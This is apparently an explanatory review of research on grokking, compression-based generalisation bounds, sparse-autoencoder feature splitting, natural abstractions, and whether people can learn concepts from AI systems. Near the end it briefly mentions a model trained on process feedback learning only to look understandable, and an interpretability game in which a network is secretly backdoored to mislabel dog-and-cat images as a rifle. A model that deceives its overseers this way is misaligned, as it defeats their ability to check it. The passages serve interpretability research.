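If a network replaces thousands of stored answers with one method, it should become easier to compress. This is hard to test because the number of parameters never changes and most of their digits don't matter. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) therefore coarse-grains the parameters, discarding detail that doesn't affect the network's behaviour, and then compresses what remains. The compressed networks are 30 to 40 times smaller than with simpler methods. Their compressed size, used as a measure of complexity, rose as networks without weight decay or a similar penalty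 memorised the training answers.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for measuring networks in this way. Many parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour, so a description of a network needn't specify one setting exactly. The paper proves that there is a two-part code for neural networks, and that the code's excess length depends on how much of this redundancy the trained network has.

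*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) tracked several measures of complexity as networks learned modular arithmetic, and found that they fell together when the networks began to generalise. The paper interprets the long delay before generalisation as a period of complex memorisation that ends in a simpler solution, but presents this as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof.

A fall that coincides with generalisation might be only a side effect. Sheppard and colleagues come closer to testing for a causal link. They trained a second network to compress the transformer's internal activity, and rewarded the transformer for activity that the second network could compress well. With weight decay, the typical run grokked in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. Without weight decay, the reward cut the number of steps more than a hundredfold in the best case. These figures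 leave out the work of training the second network. Still, the results suggest that pressure towards regular internal activity helps a network find the rule.

### What a wider network changes

These experiments kept the network's size fixed. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) varied it, training simple networks of three widths on modular arithmetic. The number of steps before grokking followed approximately

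steps ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04,

where "data" is the share of the table that the network saw in training. Doubling the width made grokking only 1.2 times faster, while 41% more data made it twice as fast. By this formula, a network would have to be about 13 times wider to grok in half the time. With only three widths, that figure is very uncertain: the stated margin of error allows anything from about 6 to 60.

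Width affected how soon the networks generalised, but much less than the data did. The time they took to generalise doesn't show whether the wider networks found a simpler or more general rule.

The design of a network can change the method it learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes earlier work in which simple one-layer networks used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a 113-hour clock. One-layer transformers used far fewer. Both kinds of network can solve the whole table, so you can't tell from perfect accuracy how many frequencies a network uses.

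It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) points out that grokking is clearest in small algorithmic tasks, and that researchers don't know whether it is universal in natural data. A table of sums follows one exact rule, whereas ordinary text contains regularities of every size, along with names and dates that a model can only memorise.

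### A guarantee that improves with scale

Language models are too complicated for anyone to work out their whole method, as Nanda and colleagues did for a network trained on addition. But it is possible to put an upper limit on how much they could have memorised. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) does this by bounding the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training text and its expected loss on fresh text. A model with a short description has little room for accidental details of its training text, so its loss on fresh text can't be much higher than its loss on the training text.

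The central quantity is the length of the model per training token:

C ≈ (N / D) × b × ln 2,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *b* is the number of bits left in each parameter after rounding. The factor ln 2 converts bits to nats. With a fixed compute budget, language models do best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 3 bits then gives 0.15 bits of model for each token. The trained model still needs about 2.9 bits to encode a typical token, so it has room for only about a twentieth of what storing the text would require.

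The bound adds four terms to the training loss:

fresh loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

*V* is the number of different tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The researchers give rough sizes for a typical model with 50,000 different tokens.

| Term | What it allows for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | The model's length, multiplied by the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
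| Σ√C | Variation in the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Mixing in a little random guessing, so that no token has a probability near zero | 0.47 |
| Rounding loss | Less accurate predictions after rounding the parameters | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8 nats. Added to a training loss of about 2 nats, this guarantees that the rounded model's loss on fresh text is below about 3.8. Random guessing would give a loss of almost 11, so the guarantee is informative. However, 1.8 nats is far larger than the gaps between training loss and fresh-text loss that researchers observe, which tend to be extremely small.

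Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and snapshots. They used sizes from 70 million parameters up, but dropped the largest, with 12 billion, because it didn't round properly. The bound improved with size because the variation Σ and the rounding loss both shrank. By their fitted formula, Σ fell from about 0.75 nats at 70 million parameters to about 0.31 at 7 billion. But the two largest terms depend only on *C*, so they stay the same if the tokens per parameter and the bits per parameter are fixed.

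A second method ignores the parameters and measures the information a model took in during training. It uses the area under the loss curve, as the simpler estimate of epiplexity does. For the Pythia models, the limit on this information was roughly

600,000 × √N bits.

By this measure, a model with 100 million parameters could contain up to 6 billion bits, or 60 per parameter. One with 10 billion parameters could contain up to 60 billion bits, or 6 per parameter. Since 4 bits are enough to store a parameter, the limit is only useful once it falls below 4 bits per parameter, at about 20 billion parameters.

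This use of the loss curve originally rested on an informal argument. In October 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proved that the area is an upper limit on a description length for the trained parameters. The proof measures that length with a code suited to the particular training algorithm, so it doesn't give a single length that holds for every code.

In this family, a hundred times as many parameters and training tokens raise the limit on the model's information only tenfold, so the limit per training token falls, leaving less room to memorise the text. That counts against the idea that larger models work mainly by storing more individual cases. It doesn't show whether they learn finer categories or more general rules, because a narrow concept also generalises if it comes up often enough. For example, a model that distinguishes spaniels from terriers can apply the distinction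 to text it has never seen.

The result also depends on enlarging the training set along with the model. If the model doubles in size and the data stay the same, *C* doubles and the guarantee based on rounding gets worse. The bound covers only new continuations of passages like those in the training text, one token at a time, so it doesn't guarantee good performance on entirely new documents.

### Categories in models of different sizes

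Shani and colleagues tested the effect of size on categories more directly, using language models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They scored how well each model's groups matched human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. In English, size made no systematic difference. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers, scored nearly as well as modern language models.

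By contrast, when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models matched the human categories better in all four languages. Shani and colleagues suggest that models are trained on much less text in these languages, and that larger models are more likely to have been trained on enough. Another possibility is that larger models learn more from the same small amount of text. Under either explanation, size seems to matter more where data are scarce.

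But this comparison cannot show whether larger models have finer categories, because the researchers set the number of groups to the number of human categories. If a large model distinguished 200 kinds of furniture, the method would still have put them into a handful of groups.

Their test of typicality, such as whether a robin is closer to "bird" than a bat is, looks at detail inside a category. The correlations with human judgments in three sets of items were:

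| Model | Parameters | 48 items | 552 items | 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 billion | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large | 0.34 billion | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The larger Llama model did slightly better than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model did not, and the smallest model in the table did best. BERT has a different design: it reads the words on both sides of a gap, while the Llama and Qwen models only predict what comes next. Designs like BERT's also did better when the researchers compared families of models with similar training data. (All the figures in the table come from the models' input layers, before any processing of context.)

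Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 snapshots of its training. Its match with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and improved only gradually over the next 450,000. The model learned the broad categories early and used most of its training compute to learn something else.

The larger OLMo 2 models in Conklin, Hosking and colleagues' comparison discarded unhelpful detail more efficiently, so size does not necessarily bring finer distinctions of every kind. A larger model may make more of the helpful distinctions and fewer of the unhelpful ones, which a simple count of categories would not show.

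### Feature splitting and the size of the measuring tool

The most vivid evidence for finer categories comes from sparse autoencoders. At each point in a text, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list from a dictionary of simpler patterns, or latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to name the concept behind each latent by looking at which texts activate it.

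When a sparse autoencoder has a larger dictionary, some concepts split into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. It cites a study in which only a third of the latents represented new concepts after the dictionary doubled in size. The others covered much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but each was active less often.

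The splitting can't be evidence that larger models have finer concepts, even though it looks like what the resolution reading of the compute claim predicts. The researchers enlarged only the autoencoder, so the language model's own concepts were the same before and after.

The autoencoder's training explains much of the splitting, because it penalises each active latent, and using one incurs a smaller penalty than using two. With a small dictionary, the autoencoder might rebuild the activity for a question mark from a "punctuation" latent and a "question" latent. If the dictionary has room for another entry, the autoencoder can store the combination as a single latent and use that instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial case in which a dictionary of 1,000 random latents gets a better overall training score than the best dictionary of two.

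*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition for avoiding such splitting. A concept tends to keep its own latent if switching the concept off leaves the possible values of the other concepts unchanged. Punctuation fails this condition because switching it off rules out question marks. Concepts that contain narrower ones are therefore especially likely to split. In a related problem called absorption, the general latent survives but has gaps. For instance, the "punctuation" latent might stop responding to question marks once another latent responds to them.

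*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting a network's features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. To test this, it trained small networks on three artificial tasks that limited how many meaningful features there could be, then analysed them with dictionaries whose sizes varied by a factor of 32. With a weak penalty on active latents, the number of features kept growing with the dictionary. With a stronger penalty, the number levelled off, and with a very strong one, the features disappeared.

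The number of features found depends partly on the autoencoder's settings. According to the paper, comparisons between networks are still valid if the settings are identical. A fair test of size would therefore train the same kind of autoencoder on a small and a large language model and see which gives more features. But "identical" is open to interpretation, because a larger model usually has a longer list of numbers at each point. A researcher could give both autoencoders the same number of latents or the same number per entry in the list, and these choices could lead to different answers.

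### Two networks that draw the same skull

Counting categories or measuring error may also fail to show how a network is organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. A similar picture can show the activity of any single unit.

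One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites as parents of the next generation. The site's program randomly changed the networks and gradually added units and connections. For comparison, the researchers took a network with the same layout, gave it random starting values, and trained it to copy the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters step by step to reduce the error. The two networks produce skulls that look the same.

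The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the later layers, and the two sides of the skull rely on the same units. Changing one weight (the strength of a single connection) can smoothly open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing any of its weights distorts the picture. The difference remained when the researchers used another kind of unit, and when they looked at combinations of units instead of single ones.

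Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts handle a regularity that one part could handle, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. The bred network uses one rule for both sides of the skull, while the trained network draws them more or less separately. Their error scores don't show this difference because both networks get every point right.

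The shortest description of something isn't necessarily unified and factored. The most compact way to draw one skull might not separate the mouth from the eyes, because a single picture doesn't show that they can move independently. A learner would normally need to see pictures in which they do.

The comparison is uneven because gradient descent fitted the network to every point of a single picture, so sharing a rule between the two sides brought no advantage. The grokking experiments, by contrast, used unseen questions to test whether a network had learned a rule, and weight decay penalised memorised answers. Visitors to Picbreeder also tended to choose pictures with obvious regularities, such as symmetry, which later pictures inherited. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to use one rule for both sides, and that grokking might be one way this happens.

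They suspect that large language models are fractured too. In three out of three attempts, GPT-3 gave the right total for 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time, though the kind of object shouldn't affect the sum. GPT-4, a later and more capable model, no longer made this mistake. Correct answers can't show whether it had formed one general method for adding or had separate methods that together covered more cases.

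### Attempts to test or repair fracture

The published responses mostly extend this work instead of disputing it. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent can do better than it did on the skull. When they kept the bred network's pattern of connections and retrained the rest, some symmetrical units appeared. They also trained a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its units more regular. Standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not make the units more regular, so the benefit depended on which connections remained, not just how many.

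Do and colleagues then varied the number of layers. They scored each network by the share of weights that a researcher could alter with an AI model still recognising the picture. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly in shallower and deeper networks. The score is an imperfect measure of shared rules, because it also counts weights that hardly affect the picture.

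Other researchers changed the search instead of the network. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. One resulting skull came from a network that was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but that network had no separate controls for the mouth and eyes. Sheppard and colleagues found that when they rewarded compressible activity, networks that draw a butterfly developed more regular units. They also mention Nick Cammarata's 2026 argument that the units of neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They think this would not settle the matter, because a representation that can be described accurately may still be badly organised.

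Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, test whether a network uses shared rules without relying on how its units look. Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built a network by hand in which one weight sets the slope of both arms, and trained others from scratch to draw the same V. They then trained each network further on the right arm only, repeatedly making it steeper and returning it to its original slope. The left arm should follow the right one and come back with it if both arms share a rule, but may drift out of shape if they don't.

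The hand-built networks kept the left arm substantially better, and bred networks did better than trained ones in a similar test with pictures. But changing the slope too much in one step could break the shared rule.

Like most of these experiments, this one compared ways of organising a network, not sizes. Only two of the 2026 studies described here varied network size. One changed the width and measured the time to grok, and Do and colleagues changed the depth, but neither study counted categories. Repeating Lehman and Stanley's test on networks of several widths, all with the same training data, would show more directly whether extra parameters make networks more or less likely to share rules.

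## Why finer categories and deeper rules are hard for people in different ways

A larger network may learn finer categories, more general rules or both, and people could find either hard to understand. That difficulty matters for anyone who hopes to learn from a network by looking inside it. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes this approach, called "microscope AI". People would train a model to predict a large body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a network) and act on what they learned, without ever having the model itself act in the world.

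Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, used Google Translate to explain the idea. Users see only its translations, but a microscope would show them everything the translation network had learned about language. According to Hubinger, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for themselves, and that the same tools would be more useful for checking models for faults.

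Go was an early test. AlphaGo had beaten the best human players, and in a review of the post, the researcher Daniel Filan noted that stronger programs had been freely available for some time. Players had learned new corner sequences from the programs' moves and used their estimates of who was winning to review games. But Filan knew of nothing new about Go that anyone had learned by looking at the programs' internals.

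### From confused to crisp to alien

Olah drew a graph of how easy models are to understand as they get stronger. The weakest, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy for anyone to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Concepts then become clearer until the model is about as capable as a person. Beyond that, Olah guessed, they stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

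The evidence for the middle of the graph came from networks that classify images. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The end of the graph where abstractions become alien was a hypothesis. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would fall, Olah speculated that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. If so, the decline in the graph would mean that useful concepts take more and more work to understand.

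Olah later warned against taking the graph too seriously. In a reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he said he had made it for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition. He also listed other possible reasons why weaker image models are confusing. They may have memorised more of their training data or stored more concepts in the same units, or the pattern may be specific to vision. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the graph fits language models at all, since the smallest transformers are easier to interpret than large ones.

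### Two ways for a concept to be alien

The word "alien" covers two different obstacles. With finer categories, each one may be easy to understand, but there may be too many to hold in mind. Suppose a network distinguishes a million kinds of object and a person needs one minute to understand each. Going through them all would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, and the person would have forgotten most of them by the end. (Feature splitting creates a similar burden, even when it comes from the measuring tool.)

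Olah's picture of success includes this burden. Hubinger reports that Olah imagined translating a network into computer code that people can read, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. No line of that code would need to be strange. Filan objected that Olah's team had worked by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, which Filan did not expect to scale.

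A single concept can also be too big for anyone to memorise. An oak's genome, for example, is hundreds of millions of letters long, though a biologist can still refer to it, store it and look up parts of it.

A deeper rule can be hard to understand even when it is short. It may rest on unfamiliar ideas, or it may have logical depth, meaning that it takes many steps to get from the rule to anything recognisable. Someone in 1600 could have read that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but would have needed mathematics that Newton had not yet developed to see why planets therefore follow ellipses.

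External aids such as paper help people follow deep rules more than they help them use fine categories. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram considers what minds with far more than the human brain's about 100 trillion connections might do. He argues that all computing systems above a low threshold can perform equally sophisticated computations, so size matters for the particular things brains do, such as turning large amounts of sensory data into decisions. If so, a person with enough paper and time could follow any derivation one step at a time. Paper doesn't help much with recognising at a glance which of a million categories applies.

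### Whether capable learners end up with human concepts

Neither obstacle would matter much if capable learners mostly used the same concepts as people. John Wentworth, whose hopes for finding human values inside a network came up earlier, has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims:

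1. Many different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions.
2. These are mostly the abstractions that people use.
3. They come from the small amount of information about a thing that affects other things far away.

A water bottle illustrates the third claim. It contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. Most of the detail about individual particles gets lost in noise before it can affect anything across the room. Wentworth has proved a version of this for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Over a long enough distance, the only information that survives is what passes along almost perfectly at every step.

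He also bases an argument on how quickly children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and any way of dividing them into apples and non-apples is a possible meaning of "apple". Finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need one or two, so they must already favour a small set of possible meanings. This is good evidence that human minds share a starting point, but other minds might start from a different one.

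Wentworth's theory is mainly about coarse-graining, that is, which details a summary can drop without losing anything that matters elsewhere. A sufficient statistic similarly drops details that don't matter for a given question. Wentworth concedes that the theory can't yet handle mathematical abstractions such as groups (sets with an operation that obeys a few rules, such as addition on a 12-hour clock). He expects a more general version to cover them, but for now the theory gives less reason to expect shared rules than shared categories.

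In a comment on *The natural abstraction hypothesis*, a post reviewing the evidence, Wentworth says that people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw some. He expects the same of most concepts that AI systems use and people don't. His exception is "really huge hardware", which could handle abstractions too large to fit in a human brain. This concerns size, so it fits the first obstacle better than the second.

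In the same comment, Wentworth revises an earlier estimate of a 70% chance that the hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, such as trees and other people. The new estimate is at least 85%, but Wentworth is less sure whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

Another commenter addresses the second obstacle, suggesting that the turn towards alien concepts might resemble the change from classical to quantum physics, in which very different ideas gave better predictions. Teaching quantum mechanics to someone from 200 years ago would be very hard, because it depends on habits of thought that are difficult to convey, but it might be possible. The post adds that people have poor intuitions about quantum physics because they don't experience it in everyday life.

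Quantum mechanics is an encouraging comparison, but people discovered it unaided, so it can't show whether people could learn a theory that no human would have found.

*Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a May 2026 post, proposes a more cautious hypothesis that learners converge on similar abstractions when they have similar data, goals and designs, and may diverge when any of these changes. It compares this to evolution. Sharks, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies because they all had to swim fast through water. Squid also swim through water, but they have no backbone and look quite different.

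The post's main example is an experiment by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make it label one a toaster with high confidence. The researchers then trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. These classifiers were fooled only by changes that people could understand. For example, when an image of a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white areas became snow. Whether a classifier learned a human-like concept therefore depended on its design as well as on the data.

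Some commenters disputed the contrast with Wentworth's view. One pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because of the physics of flight, so convergence among animals itself reflects the structure of the world. Even if so, the practical warning still holds, because two learners can agree on every ordinary apple and still have different concepts. A person who finds a familiar category inside a network may therefore understand it less well than it seems.

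General measures of similarity don't settle the question either. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers re-examined evidence that more capable models represent the world more alike. They looked at what the similarity scores meant and found a more complex picture.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts are present in its network, though it never saw a human game. This supports the idea of convergence, at least for a game with fixed rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

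They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero plans by comparing possible sequences of moves. For a position where it clearly preferred one sequence to another, the researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that solves

minimise the sum of |v_i|, such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step *t*.

Here z⁺ is the activity along the preferred sequence and z⁻ the activity along the worse one. The condition requires the concept to be more strongly present throughout the preferred sequence. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

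This produced many candidates, and the researchers applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The earlier version trained on some of the examples and was tested on others. Second, the concept had to fit patterns from AlphaZero's own games better than patterns from human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 remained.

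Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally took a test on new ones. They received no names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
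| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. To check for a similar problem with the student networks, the researchers had trained some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. There was no such comparison for the grandmasters, so it is hard to tell how much they learned about the particular concepts.

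In one puzzle that shows what was new, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, let a black pawn attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White can now give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved to h6.

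Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they missed that this position called for both together. AlphaZero might recognise a finer category of positions in which the usual advice fails, or it might use a more general rule that implies both the advice and its exceptions, and the study doesn't establish which. Schut and colleagues say that it is not immediately clear what the example positions for this concept have in common. The grandmasters could therefore improve at using a concept that nobody had put into words.

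The filters also limit what the result shows about alien concepts in general. The method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, and it discarded those that a student network didn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters may never have seen the concepts that were hardest to teach.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps made from polynomials. A map in three dimensions turns three numbers into three others. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volumes around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points very close together always end up in different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, points far apart must also end up in different places, so one can always work back from the output to the input.

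In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture is false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample with the company's language model Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−¼, 0, 0). Checking this takes only school algebra. For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the day of the announcement.

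Finding the map was far harder than checking it, for reasons the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map like this could contain about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Each of the three formulas has up to 120 coefficients, for a total of up to 360. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try. The counterexample has a short description that was very hard to find, and the formulas alone give no hint of why it works.

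Other mathematicians soon explained it in geometric terms, and one day after the announcement Tao published a version that needs little specialised geometry. His starting point is multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Most cubics arise in this way from three different pairs, as in

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2).

All three products equal (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). So the map from the coefficients of the two factors to the coefficients of their product sends three distant inputs to the same output.

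Nearby inputs still go to different outputs. Suppose someone slightly changes the factors in the first pair, so that the cubic is zero at 1.01, 2 and 3.02. The linear factor must still be the one near t − 1. This works as long as the linear factor and the quadratic are never zero at the same place. Tao adds an equation that guarantees this and also fixes the relative scale of the two factors, since doubling one and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

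The two factors have five coefficients between them. Imposing the added equation and fixing one coefficient of the cubic restricts the inputs to a three-dimensional surface. The last step is to show that polynomials can convert this surface to ordinary three-dimensional space and back. Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The argument thus replaces about 1,300 apparent coincidences with one, which is the kind of gain in understanding that Friedman described.

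*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains less than some other attempts. It uses simple properties to account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but leaves the coefficients unexplained.

Mathematicians had not found the counterexample in 87 years, but experts could understand most of it within about a day. That is encouraging for short but unfamiliar results, though it is only one case. It was also a favourable one, because the answer was easy to check and its explanation uses ideas about factors and roots that mathematicians have had for centuries. A result that needed entirely new concepts could take much longer to understand.

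### What might help with each obstacle

Summaries and search tools are the natural way to help people handle many fine categories. If a million categories form a tree with ten branches at each level, a person can reach any one of them in six choices. Programmers already work this way on software that no single person has read in full. But a summary also discards detail, and it may merge the categories that someone needed to tell apart. Search works best when people know what they are looking for.

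Hubinger suggests going further and replacing the unaided person with an "amplified overseer", a person helped by AI systems. He thinks interpretability might then keep improving beyond human level, or at least level off at a high point. He argues for this but reports no experiment to support it.

A game that Olah's team was using could help test such tools. One researcher secretly changes a network, for example by making it label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must find the change by examining the network, without seeing its mistakes. Repeating the game with larger networks would show whether better search tools still work as the number of categories grows. It would also show the danger of summaries, because a summary that described the network as good at recognising dogs and cats would miss the fault.

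To understand deep rules, people instead need teaching and worked derivations. A summary of the Jacobian result, such as "the conjecture is false in three dimensions", is accurate but doesn't help readers understand the counterexample. A proof checker can confirm the result but doesn't explain it either. Tao's account helps because it breaks the unfamiliar counterexample into steps that readers can follow. AI can help produce such accounts. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

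Teaching helps little when there are too many concepts to learn. The grandmasters saw about 12 difficult puzzles for each concept, so a thousand concepts would take about 12,000 puzzles, even if pupils learned every concept they were taught.

People could also train models to use concepts that are easier to understand. According to Hubinger, Olah saw promise in giving a model feedback on how it reaches an answer as well as on the answer, but recognised that the model might learn only to look understandable. *The natural abstraction hypothesis* argues that this risk grows if the concepts that work best are very different from human ones, because the training then conflicts with doing the task well.

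The teaching study and the Jacobian case give some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar ideas from AI systems, but neither compares remedies. Researchers could do so by giving one group a search tool and another a course of worked examples, then testing both groups on two networks, one with a great many simple categories and one with a single unfamiliar rule. If numerous categories and unfamiliar rules are as different as obstacles as they appear, the search tool should help more with the first network and the worked examples more with the second.
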